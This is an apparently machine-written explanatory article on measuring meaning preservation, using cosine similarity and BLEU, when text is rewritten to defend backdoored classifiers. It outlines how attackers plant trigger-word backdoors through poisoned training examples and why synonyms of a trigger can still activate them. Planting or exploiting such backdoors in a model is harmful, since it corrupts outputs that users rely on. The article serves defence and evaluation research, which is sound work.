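# Measuring whether synonym replacement and back-translation preserve meaning: cosine similarity and BLEU

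## How meaning preservation is scored: cosine similarity, BLEU and labels

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Attackers sometimes tamper with a classifier before users run it, so that a particular word or phrase makes it output the label they want. Some defences leave the tampered classifier unchanged and rewrite each text before it reaches the classifier. Synonym replacement swaps some of the words for listed synonyms. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, which rewords it.

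*BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes the problem of repairing a tampered classifier. The classifier labels ordinary text correctly but outputs the attacker's label when the text contains a trigger, which is a word, several words or a sentence pattern that the attacker chose. The attacker typically plants this behaviour by adding training examples that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's label, and wants the correct label whether or not the trigger is present.

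Rewriting a text is a crude defence against triggers. If the trigger is a word and the rewriting happens to replace it, the classifier no longer has anything to react to. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which uses back-translation through German as a baseline defence, explains that the method assumes triggers do not survive rewording while normal texts keep their meaning. It also objects that this is a lot to assume about both the trigger and the clean texts.

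The claim that rewriting preserves the meaning of normal texts needs evidence. If rewriting turns a complaint into a compliment, the classifier's output no longer applies to what the user wrote. Reading thousands of before-and-after pairs is slow, so researchers usually report a score instead, either the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the two texts or the BLEU score of the rewritten text against the original.

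### Cosine similarity

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list has the same length for every text (384 numbers for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular encoder), so a program can compare any two texts by comparing their lists. Picture each list as an arrow that starts at the origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

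cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the denominator is 25 and the cosine is 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine does not depend on the arrows' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, score exactly 1. Arrows at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

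Whether the angle between two embeddings reflects meaning depends on how the encoder was trained. Many encoders now in use follow the method introduced in *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). Reimers and Gurevych started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and averaged its output vectors over all the tokens of a sentence (tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a program treats as units). Averages from plain BERT made poor embeddings, so they trained the model further on about a million sentence pairs from two collections, each pair labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The method also cut the time needed to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds, because it computes one embedding per sentence, whereas BERT had to process every pair together.

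Reimers and Gurevych checked the result on sentence pairs that came with relatedness scores from 0 to 5, asking whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the scores. On average over seven test sets, the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) rose from 54.81 for plain BERT averages to 74.89 for the retrained model. The retrained model was therefore better at ranking pairs by relatedness, but closely related sentences can differ in meaning, as a sentence and its denial do. Rank correlation also depends only on order, so it gives no reason to think that 0.8, or any other fixed cosine, is the point above which meaning is preserved. Anyone who sets a similarity threshold (the score above which they accept a rewritten text as having the same meaning) needs some other justification.

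There is also a trap in the word "similarity". The formula in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which describes an encoder from Google, converts the cosine into an angle first:

sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π

On this scale the pair (3, 4) and (4, 3) scores 0.91 instead of 0.96, and arrows at right angles score 0.5 instead of 0. A reported "similarity above 0.5" may therefore be a modest requirement or no requirement at all, depending on which formula the paper's code uses.

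Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of large language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure the cosine similarity between each rewrite and its original. The average per model version ranged from 0.899 to 0.946, while random pairs of different abstracts averaged 0.109. The score therefore separates rewrites from unrelated texts by a wide margin.

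Cosine similarity is much worse at separating a careful rewrite from a careless one. Nakajima and Mizuno also counted how many of the numbers in each original reappeared in the rewrite. For Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, the average share was 0.748, counting abstracts with no numbers as 1. Among abstracts that contain numbers, the share works out to about 63%. Some of the loss is only formatting, since "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counts as missing. Yet the average cosine for the same model was at least 0.899. Two people then read 80 rewrites, by Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-5, alongside the originals. They found missing method names, a "weakly" dropped from the description of an increase, a titration procedure that the original never mentions, and a finding about Eurasians narrowed to "Europeans and East Asians".

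By comparison, the rule of thumb in *Beyond surface form* (2025), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech, looks generous. It treats a cosine above 0.6 as generally a sign of preserved meaning and one below 0.4 as a sign of loss. The study uses a different encoder and a very different kind of text, so the scales may not match. But if they are similar, 0.6 falls in the wide gap between the scores of rewrites and those of unrelated texts, and hardly any rewrite would score that low.

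Cosine similarity seems weakest at detecting small changes inside long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence of more than forty words about grant funding that "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" gives a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions, computed with the encoder SONAR. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. One pair and one encoder can't establish a general rule, but the example shows that two sentences can have a high cosine even when one reverses the other's claim.

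### BLEU against the original

BLEU is older, and anyone can check how it computes a score. Researchers at IBM introduced it in 2002 to grade machine translation by counting how many word sequences a program's translation shared with a human one. When BLEU is used to score rewriting, the original text takes the place of the human translation, so a score of 100 means the rewriting changed nothing. For a defence, that is a failure, because the unchanged text still contains its trigger.

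The calculation has four parts. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, give the formulas in the form used here.

**Clipped precision** (pₙ) is the share of n-grams, or sequences of n neighbouring tokens, in the rewritten text that also occur in the original. BLEU uses pₙ for each n from 1 to 4. Clipping means that each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the original. The example sentence below contains "to" three times, so a rewrite consisting of "to" repeated nineteen times has a one-word precision of 3/19. Without clipping, it would be 19/19.

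**Geometric mean.** Multiply the four precisions and take the fourth root. Because they multiply, a single zero makes the whole product zero.

BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision alone would favour a rewrite that keeps a few phrases from the original and drops the rest. If the rewritten text has c tokens and the original has r, the penalty BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

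BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

**Smoothing.** This is an optional repair for the zeros. The worked example first goes without it.

### One sentence, four rewrites

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022), a study of rewriting defences, includes an appendix showing what each defence does to the sentence "I think you need to make a few different choices to get yourself ..." The sentence has 18 words and a full stop, or 19 tokens, so it contains 18 two-token sequences, 17 three-token sequences and 16 four-token sequences.

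Back-translation changed "get" to "find", so one word, two pairs ("to get" and "get yourself"), three triples and four sequences of four no longer match. That leaves matches for 18 of 19 words, 16 of 18 pairs, 14 of 17 triples and 12 of 16 sequences of four. The product of these fractions is 168/323, or 0.520, and its fourth root is 0.849. The length has not changed, so there is no penalty, and the score is 84.9.

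Another of their methods, in which BERT fills in a blanked-out word, changed "different" to "hard". Most readers would say this changes the advice, because hard choices are not the same as different ones. The counts are the same as before, since "different" is also at least three tokens from either end of the sentence, so the score is again 84.9.

Inserting "do not" before "need" makes the sentence give the opposite advice. The new sentence has 21 tokens, including all 19 original ones. The insertion breaks one pair ("you need"), two triples and three sequences of four, and the original's other sequences still match. The precisions are 19/21, 17/20, 15/19 and 13/18, their product is 0.438, and the BLEU score is 81.4.

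The last example is a paraphrase that keeps the gist: "You should choose differently if you want to end up where you would like to be." Eight of its 17 tokens match the original. The total is still eight if the program ignores capital letters, because "you" then occurs three times here but only twice in the original, and clipping removes the extra one. Five pairs match ("you want", "want to", "where you", "to be" and "be" with the full stop), as do two triples, but no sequence of four does. The closest is "you want to end", where the original has "you want to be". The four-token precision is therefore zero, which makes BLEU zero.

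| Rewrite | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "get" becomes "find" | 18/19 | 16/18 | 14/17 | 12/16 | 1 | 84.9 |
| "different" becomes "hard" | 18/19 | 16/18 | 14/17 | 12/16 | 1 | 84.9 |
| "do not" before "need" | 19/21 | 17/20 | 15/19 | 13/18 | 1 | 81.4 |
| The paraphrase | 8/17 | 5/16 | 2/15 | 0/14 | 0.889 | 0 |

As a measure of meaning, this ranking is nearly backwards, since the reversed advice scores 81.4 and the faithful paraphrase scores 0. Tavakolian and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem: "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today" share two words but no two-word sequence. The ranking is correct as a measure of how much wording survived, which is all BLEU computes. *Beyond surface form* uses BLEU to measure wording. Its aim is to change the wording of a text and keep the content, so it hopes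 for a low BLEU and a high cosine. Other papers may instead offer a high BLEU as evidence that their rewriting did no harm.

The brevity penalty barely mattered in these examples, but it can be the main factor in a score. If the rewriting cut the sentence off after "choices", every n-gram of the remaining ten tokens would still match, so all four precisions would be 1. The penalty, e^(1 − 19/10), would lower the score to 40.7.

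### Smoothing, pooling and other settings

BLEU can give a decent paraphrase a score of 0 when it is applied to a single sentence, because the paraphrase may share no sequence of four words with the reference. Chen and Cherry (2014) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* that the metric was designed for whole documents, where at least one such sequence nearly always matches. They compared seven ways of replacing the zeros with small values, and all seven improved agreement with human judges on individual sentences. For translations into English, the correlation rose from 0.165 without smoothing to 0.236 with the best method. When judges preferred one translation of a sentence to another, unsmoothed BLEU ranked the two in the same order about 58% of the time and the best smoothed version about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

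The paraphrase above has four defensible BLEU scores, depending on the smoothing. The standard code, sacrebleu's *bleu.py*, offers three methods. The default replaces the first zero count with one half, the next with one quarter, and so on, which gives 14.5. The "floor" option replaces each zero count with 0.1 and gives 9.7. The "add-k" option adds one to the matches and to the totals for every sequence longer than one word, and gives 19.0. NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, applies smoothing only if the user asks for it, and without it the score is 0. NLTK also reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1, while sacrebleu uses 0 to 100, which makes it even easier to compare papers carelessly.

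Document-level BLEU adds up the matches and totals over all sentences before taking the mean and applying the penalty. For the "find" rewrite and the paraphrase together, the pooled counts are 26 of 36, 21 of 34, 16 of 32 and 12 of 30. These give a score of 51.7, compared with 42.5 for the plain average of the two sentence scores. Pooling gives the paraphrase credit for its partial matches, but it also hides that one of the two texts kept no four-word sequence.

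Even the way text is split into tokens changes the BLEU score. If the full stop stays attached to "be", the example sentence has 18 tokens and replacing "get" with "find" scores 83.9 instead of 84.9. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations after preparing the text in several common ways, and BLEU shifted by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8. Scores are hard to compare without knowing these settings, but Post found that papers often left them out. Post wrote sacrebleu, which prints its settings next to each score, partly to fix this.

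### Why long texts score high

The settings are a nuisance. Text length is a bigger problem, because it changes what a given score means. One swapped word spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four, however long the text is. Everything else still matches. For a text of L tokens, with one swap at least three tokens from either end and a new word that occurs nowhere in the original, the four precisions multiply out neatly:

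p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ = (L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2))

With L = 19, this is 14 × 12 / (19 × 17) = 168/323, as before. Other lengths give very different scores for the same edit.

| Tokens in the text | BLEU after one interior swap |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 65.8 |
| 19 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 94.8 |
| 100 | 97.4 |

In a seven-token sentence, every four-token sequence contains the middle word, so replacing that word reduces the BLEU score to zero. Replacing one interior word in a 100-token text leaves 99 of 100 single tokens, 97 of 99 two-token sequences, 95 of 98 three-token sequences and 93 of 97 four-token sequences matching. The score is 97.4 whether the new word is a perfect synonym or an antonym. Inserting a single "not" into the middle of such a text gives 97.5. Changing the first word lowers the score less, because it affects only one n-gram of each size. In the example sentence, changing the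 opening "I" to "We" gives 94.3, almost ten points more than an interior swap.

So a BLEU of 90 on long product reviews and a BLEU of 65 on one-line comments might reflect the same amount of editing per text. A dataset's average BLEU depends as much on the length of its texts as on what the rewriting did to them. Cosine similarity has no such simple formula, but the grant-funding sentence suggests a similar dilution, since replacing one word in forty with its opposite hardly changed the direction of the sentence's embedding.

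### Meaning, true label and predicted label

Cosine similarity and BLEU don't use a classifier, but researchers nearly always compute them to interpret a classifier's output. They take a high score to mean that the text kept its meaning, and therefore its correct class, so if the classifier's answer changed, the classifier is responsible. The worked example showed that a text can score high even though its meaning changed. The correct class can also change when the meaning is preserved.

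A text has a meaning, a true label (the class a careful human reader would give it) and a predicted label (the class the classifier gives it). Rewriting the text can change any one of these without changing the others.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a study of attacks that fool classifiers by swapping words, give an example in which the true label changes but the meaning does not. In a task that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the passage's class. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts are a real example. For a detector whose classes are "human-written" and "AI-rewritten", having a language model rewrite an abstract changes the true label by definition, yet the average cosine similarity is around 0.9. The same problem arises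 in any task where the class depends on style, such as identifying dialect or authorship. Back-translation is especially unsuitable for such texts, and a cosine score would not reveal the label change.

A rewrite can also change the meaning without changing the true label. Morris and colleagues give the example of turning Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" into a question about a winter's day. If the task is to date the English, the true label is still Early Modern. Similarly, Sagar and colleagues were sorting comments into toxic and not toxic, and the rewrites of the example sentence, which tell someone to make hard choices or that they need not change at all, are no more toxic than the original. But for a classifier that detects whether a comment recommends a change, the inserted "do not" alters the true label. Whether a change in meaning alters the label therefore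 depends on the task and can't be determined from the two sentences alone.

The predicted label can also change when the meaning doesn't. In Morris and colleagues' opening example, a version of BERT trained on film reviews labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive, although the reviewer's opinion is clearly the same.

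| Change | Task | Meaning | True label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why" to "wherefore" | dating the English | holds | can change | depends on the classifier |
| "summer's" to "winter's" | dating the English | changes | holds | depends on the classifier |
| "different" to "hard" | toxic or not | changes | holds | depends on the classifier |
| "film" to "films" | positive or negative review | holds | holds | changed |
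| "riveting" to "baffling" | positive or negative review | changes | probably changes | changed |

In the last row, from the same study, an attack program changed a review praising a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the predicted label went from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, though a careful reader might well agree that the new text is negative.

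### What a label flip can be

A label flip is a change in the predicted label after someone rewrites the text. It can be a repair, which is what the defender wants. For example, a trigger in a toxic comment makes a tampered classifier output "not toxic", and when synonym replacement happens to remove the trigger, the output becomes "toxic". A flip can also be damage, when the classifier labels a clean text correctly but mislabels it after a rewording that preserves its meaning. Or it can be a correct response, when the rewriting changes the meaning enough to change the true label and the classifier predicts the new label.

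The defender cannot tell these cases apart. At the moment of use, they have the text, its rewrite, two different predicted labels and perhaps a similarity score, but not the true label. The back-translation baseline in *Probe before You Talk* treats a change in the model's response after rewording as a sign of a trigger. This is reasonable if rewording rarely changes the response to clean texts, since each such change is a false alarm.

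In an experiment, researchers know the true labels, at least for the original texts, so they can tell which flips are errors and which are corrections. Overall accuracy can still mislead them. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean texts correctly. Rewriting makes it mislabel five of those and, by luck, correctly label three it had got wrong. Clean accuracy, the share of untampered texts that the classifier labels correctly, falls by only two points, from 80% to 78%, although eight predictions changed. Counting flips also misses some errors. If rewriting changes a text's true label but a previously correct prediction stays the same, the classifier is now wrong about the rewritten text, and the count doesn't include that error.

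The correct response is the hardest to identify because someone has to read the rewritten text and label it again. An evaluation that keeps the original label will count the "baffling" review as the classifier's mistake. The similarity score is supposed to make relabeling unnecessary by establishing in advance that the true labels haven't changed. To do that, it must be low whenever a rewrite changes the correct label, but replacing "different" with "hard" and "get" with "find" both scored 84.9.

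## Synonym replacement and back-translation as defences against a hidden trigger

The sentence about making "a few different choices" comes from a short study at Saarland University. Sagar and colleagues tried five ways of rewriting comments to protect a tampered toxicity classifier. They measured how often the attack still worked, the clean accuracy, and how similar the rewritten comments were to the originals. From these numbers they concluded that rewriting had preserved the comments' meaning. The defence worked fairly well against this attack, but the conclusion about meaning is much weaker, as their detailed results table shows.

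### An attack that needs every trigger word

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, designed the attack to avoid two weaknesses of earlier ones. A rare trigger word such as "cf" is easy to spot, because deleting it makes the text much more predictable to a language model. A whole trigger sentence is harder to spot, but fragments of it tend to trigger the attack too. Yang and colleagues tampered with a film-review classifier so that a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend would trigger the attack. The shorter "I have watched this movie with my friends", which an honest reviewer might well write, produced the attacker's label 94.41% of the time, compared with 95.97% for the full sentence.

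Their alternative uses several ordinary words, three in the main experiments, and takes effect only when all of them are present. For film reviews, one set was "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The attacker first trains a normal classifier, then inserts all three words at random positions in some of the training texts and changes the label to the one they want. In other texts the attacker inserts only two of the three words and keeps the correct label, which trains the classifier to ignore incomplete sets. At this stage the attacker adjusts only the trigger words' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers BERT looks up for each word before processing a text. On a collection of Wikipedia comments, the full set produced the attacker's label 98.50% of the time, compared with an average of 10.27% for sentences with only part of the set.

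This design is easy to defend against, since changing any one of the three words should disable the attack. Replacing a word with a synonym should work as well as deleting it, because the attacker never modified the synonym's embedding.

### Five ways of rewriting a comment

Sagar and colleagues used the same collection of Wikipedia comments, each labelled toxic or not toxic, and a tampered version of BERT. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A program excluded punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "you", picked 30% of the remaining words at random, and replaced each with a randomly chosen synonym. Another version first tagged each word's part of speech, so that verbs would be replaced only with verbs.

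Word filling hid 30% of the content words one at a time, and BERT predicted each one from its context. Character deletion removed one letter from 30% of the content words. Back-translation used MarianMT, a set of open translation models, to turn each comment into German and back into English, so the share of words changed was not fixed. The baseline was ONION, an older defence that deletes words whose removal makes the text more predictable.

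| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Runtime (minutes) | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.44 | 99.18 | – | – | – |
| ONION | 68.91 | 67.76 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Synonym replacement | 80.23 | 26.95 | 0.30 | 0.8114 | – |
| Synonym replacement with part-of-speech tags | 81.54 | 22.68 | 25.36 | 0.8258 | – |
| Word filling | 81.19 | 34.76 | 37.48 | 0.8527 | – |
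| Character deletion | 80.35 | 34.05 | 0.11 | 0.8013 | – |
| Back-translation | 79.88 | 43.43 | 141.9 | 0.8492 | 43.79 |

The figures come from 5,000 texts. The five rewriting methods cut the attack success rate from 99.18% to between 22.68% and 43.43%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.56 points. ONION did badly on both measures, which is unsurprising because Yang and colleagues designed the attack to get past this kind of check.

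Chance explains much of this. If there were three trigger words, as in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, and the program changed each content word with probability 0.3, all three triggers would survive with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Character deletion left an attack success rate of 34.05% and word filling 34.76%. The match is closer than it should be, because a classifier also gives some comments the attacker's label by ordinary error, but the estimate is roughly right. With a probability of 0.5, the same calculation gives 12.5%, and Sagar and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell as low as 10% when they changed more of the words. Synonym replacement lowered the rate below the estimate, perhaps because the program skips words that WordNet doesn't list and so changes common nouns like the triggers more often.

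By the same calculation, about 70% of attacks would still work if the trigger were a single word. So the study tested rewriting against an attack that is unusually easy to stop by rewriting.

Synonym replacement can also fail because a synonym of a trigger word may still activate the backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) examined language models whose tampered training data contained the phrase "Give your honest opinion." Replacing "honest" with "truthful" still produced the attackers' chosen label in 93.35% to 99.67% of cases, depending on the dataset, and replacing it with "candid" did so in 66.70% to 95.61%. This is probably because the models represent the synonyms in similar ways, so tampering that affects one word also affects the others.

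### What an average cosine above 0.8 leaves out

Sagar and colleagues report that cosine similarity stayed above 0.8 for every method, which they take as a sign that the rewritten texts remained similar to the originals. In their introduction, they write that synonym replacement and character deletion cause "almost no loss in the meaning".

Their own sample output is hard to reconcile with that. With part-of-speech tags, synonym replacement made the example sentence begin "I consider you demand to make a few different choices" and end "where you deprivation to be". "Demand" can replace "need" in "the job needs patience", but not here. "Deprivation" is a synonym of the noun "want", as in "freedom from want", but the sentence uses "want" as a verb. The tags were supposed to prevent that choice, but didn't here. Without tags, the same verb became "neediness". Readers would struggle to work out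 the advice without knowing the original sentence.

The average cosine for synonym replacement with tags was 0.8258. Sagar and colleagues give no score for the sample sentence, so it can't be compared with that average. If the sentence scored about 0.83, then a cosine of 0.83 is compatible with near-nonsense. If it scored far lower, then individual scores can fall well below the average, and they did not report that variation. Neither possibility supports the claim that the meaning survived.

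BLEU, unlike the cosine, can be worked out by hand from the printed sentence. Three of its 19 tokens differ from the original, which gives a score of 63.7, well above back-translation's average of 43.79. Back-translation's own sample, in which only "get" became "find", scores 84.9, almost twice that average. The comparison is rough because Sagar and colleagues don't state their BLEU settings and the comments vary in length. Still, back-translation probably changed a typical comment a good deal more than its printed sample suggests.

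A score of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. Sagar and colleagues cite Sentence-BERT but don't say which of the many models by that name they used. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of sentences for nineteen encoders. It was 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.549 for plain BERT, 0.696 for E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences. With GPT-2, a rewrite scoring 0.8 would be less similar to its original than two unrelated sentences usually are to each other.

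That extreme case probably doesn't apply here. In Parupudi's measurements, four encoders from the Sentence-BERT family had average cosine similarities between 0.016 and 0.051, so 0.8 was most likely far above the score of unrelated comments.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines of six encoders with people's similarity ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, on 1,379 pairs of sentences. Of the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, people rated between 29.0% and 73.4% that high, depending on the encoder. For three encoders of the Sentence-BERT family, the range was 63.9% to 73.4%. Even with the best encoder, people rated about a quarter of the pairs above the threshold lower than 0.8.

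These percentages won't transfer exactly to rewritten comments. People rated only 24.5% of Tacheny's pairs 0.8 or higher, and a rewrite is made from its original, so a high cosine may correctly indicate similar meaning more often for rewrites than for those pairs. But rewriting programs make errors that are rare in sentences people wrote, such as putting a noun where a verb belongs.

### What a steady clean accuracy leaves out

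Sagar and colleagues also cite clean accuracy, which barely changed under any of their methods, and write that this "assures that the meaning of the sentences is successfully retained". But a comment can lose its meaning and keep its true label, and a small net change in accuracy can hide many label flips that cancel out.

Consider back-translation, where clean accuracy fell from 82.44% to 79.88%. Let D be the share of texts whose predicted label went from correct to wrong (damage) and R the share whose label went from wrong to correct (repair). With only two classes, every label flip is one or the other, so the share of texts with a label flip is D + R. The accuracies reveal only the difference:

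D − R = 82.44 − 79.88 = 2.56

The total is smallest when there are no repairs. Then R = 0, D = 2.56, and 2.56% of the texts have a new label.

The total is largest when R is as large as possible. The classifier mislabelled 100 − 82.44 = 17.56% of the texts before back-translation, so R can't exceed 17.56%. At that limit, D is 17.56 + 2.56 = 20.12% and the total is 37.68%. Back-translation would then have corrected all of the classifier's original mistakes and caused new ones on other texts, which is extremely unlikely but consistent with the published accuracies. If all 5,000 texts were clean, between 128 and 1,884 labels flipped.

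The same reasoning applies to the other methods.

| Method | Fall in clean accuracy (points) | Fewest possible label flips (%) | Most possible label flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 2.21 | 2.21 | 37.33 |
| Synonym replacement with part-of-speech tags | 0.90 | 0.90 | 36.02 |
| Word filling | 1.25 | 1.25 | 36.37 |
| Character deletion | 2.09 | 2.09 | 37.21 |
| Back-translation | 2.56 | 2.56 | 37.68 |

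A change from a correct answer to a wrong one is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies what happens when a developer replaces one version of a model with another, defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. For back-translation, the rate is at least 2.56/82.44, or 3.1%, and at most 20.12/82.44, or 24.4%. The lower rate might be acceptable in a defence, but the higher one would not be.

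This analysis assumes that the "clean accuracy" column contains accuracies, but it may not. The share of 5,000 texts that a classifier labels correctly must be a multiple of 0.02%, yet four of the seven figures (68.91, 80.23, 81.19 and 80.35) are not. Either the number of clean texts was not 5,000, or the column holds a different statistic. Yang and colleagues, whose instructions Sagar and colleagues followed to build the attack, report macro F1 for toxicity. For each class, this score combines the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, and then averages the two classes. Their figure for the tampered classifier on these comments was 80.81, close to 82.44. If the column holds F1 scores, the exact bounds no longer follow, though damage and repair can still offset each other.

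*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) measured where real rewriting falls between the bounds for a different task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. It used 1,126 examples in which people had confirmed that the paraphrase kept the meaning. BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 72.11% to 72.55%, but its predictions changed on 9.50% of the examples. Solving the same two equations gives damage of about 4.5% and repairs of about 5.0%. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that paraphrasing had no effect or helped slightly.

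Verma and colleagues also found that RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, changed 5.5% of its correct predictions and 20.88% of its wrong ones, which makes sense if the wrong ones tend to be close calls. If the 20.88% rate also applied to the 17.56% of comments that Sagar and colleagues' classifier got wrong, back-translation would correct the predictions for 3.67% of all comments and make 6.23% wrong, flipping about 10% of labels in total. This is a guess, because the rate comes from a different task. The true figure could easily be higher, since nobody screened the back-translated comments as Verma and colleagues screened their paraphrases.

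Changes in individual answers also cancel out in newer language models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' answers to original questions with their most common answers to several rewordings. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of a set of maths problems either way, but its outcome changed on 9.72% of them. A small Qwen model had the same accuracy, 16.9%, on a set of factual questions before and after rewording, but its outcome changed on 23.12%. Some of the Qwen changes are less serious than that figure suggests, because the grading has three outcomes and moving from a wrong answer to no answer doesn't affect accuracy. Still, Faghih and colleagues attribute much of the apparent stability to "offsetting errors".

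*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, on paraphrases that kept the meaning. Paraphrasing changed the label for 0.06% to 0.80% of the texts that the models had confidently rated safe, and for 35.71% to 75.00% of those they had confidently rated unsafe. Round values such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that the unsafe group was small, so the exact rates may be unreliable, but the gap is large. If a toxicity classifier behaves the same way and most of the test comments are harmless, rewriting could make it miss a large share of the toxic comments it would otherwise detect, while its overall accuracy barely changes.

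### Why high similarity can mean weak protection

Leaving more of a comment unchanged tends to raise its cosine similarity and BLEU score, but also the chance that the triggers survive. A defender who knew the trigger words could avoid this trade-off by changing only those words. Without that knowledge, the defender has to change many words blindly, most of them harmless.

Sagar and colleagues' results hint at this tension, but only weakly. Order the five methods from lowest to highest cosine and from lowest to highest attack success rate. The differences between each method's two ranks are 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 10, so the rank correlation is

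1 − (6 × 10) / (5 × 24) = 0.5

A positive correlation means that methods with higher similarity tended to stop fewer attacks. But five methods have only 120 possible orderings, and 27 of them would give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a result like this would occur by chance more than one time in five. Synonym replacement with tags also doesn't fit the pattern, since it had a higher cosine similarity than synonym replacement without tags but stopped more attacks. Better-chosen synonyms can presumably preserve more of a sentence without leaving more triggers in place.

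Cosine hardly tracked clean accuracy either. The rank correlation between the two is 0.1, and back-translation has the second-highest cosine but the lowest clean accuracy. Five methods are too few to settle either question. But Sagar and colleagues treat both cosine and clean accuracy as signs of preserved meaning, and in their table the two measures rank the methods differently.

Sagar and colleagues write that back-translation had the best cosine similarity, and suggest that it changed fewer words and therefore left more triggers in place. Their table gives word filling the higher cosine, 0.8527 against 0.8492 for back-translation. The gap is small, and the error hardly affects the ranking of defences. Their explanation matters more, because it implies that a high similarity score may be a sign of a weak defence. If so, the score can't count in the defence's favour without a separate check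 on the meaning.

Their account of back-translation is plausible. A translation system isn't designed to avoid the original wording, so a plain word such as "weekend" will usually come back from German as "weekend". The slowest method by far, at 141.9 minutes, is also the least protective of the five, which fits this account.

People who build paraphrasing systems face the same tension and usually penalize overlap with the input. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) uses BLEU between the input and the output to estimate how much of the wording changed. To compare its system with a rival, it adjusts the new system until both change the wording by the same amount, then has people judge which one keeps the meaning better. A related score, iBLEU, rewards overlap with reference paraphrases and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the input. *Vector-Quantized Prompt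 Learning for Paraphrase Generation* (2023) gives the reward a weight of 0.8 and the penalty a weight of 0.2. *SMCLM* (2025) replaces the reward with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, so a system scores higher for staying close in meaning and lower for copying.

A combined score of this kind would suit a rewriting defence better than cosine similarity alone, although its weights have to be chosen and any errors in the cosine carry over into it. Sagar and colleagues report BLEU only for back-translation, so the score cannot be calculated from their table for the other four methods.

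### The measurements that were missing

Sagar and colleagues could have produced most of the missing evidence with little extra work. They already had the classifier's output for every text before and after rewriting, so they could have counted the disagreements and reported a single number instead of a range from 2.56% to 37.68%. Splitting that number by true label would have shown whether toxic comments were affected most. They could also have computed BLEU for the other four methods from texts they already had.

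A baseline cosine takes almost as little work to compute. Averaging the cosines between each original comment and the rewrite of a different comment would show how far 0.8 is above the score for unrelated text. Sagar and colleagues also ran synonym replacement and character deletion at several strengths, and plotted clean accuracy and attack success against the share of words changed. Plotting the cosine as well would have shown how similarity and protection change together within one method, which is a much better test than comparing five methods that differ in many other ways.

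Human ratings take a little more effort. For *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, three people rated each paraphrase of 200 English sentences, once for grammar and once, from 1 to 100, for similarity of meaning. A separate grammar rating is useful here because "where you deprivation to be" would score low on it even if a generous rater guessed the intended meaning.

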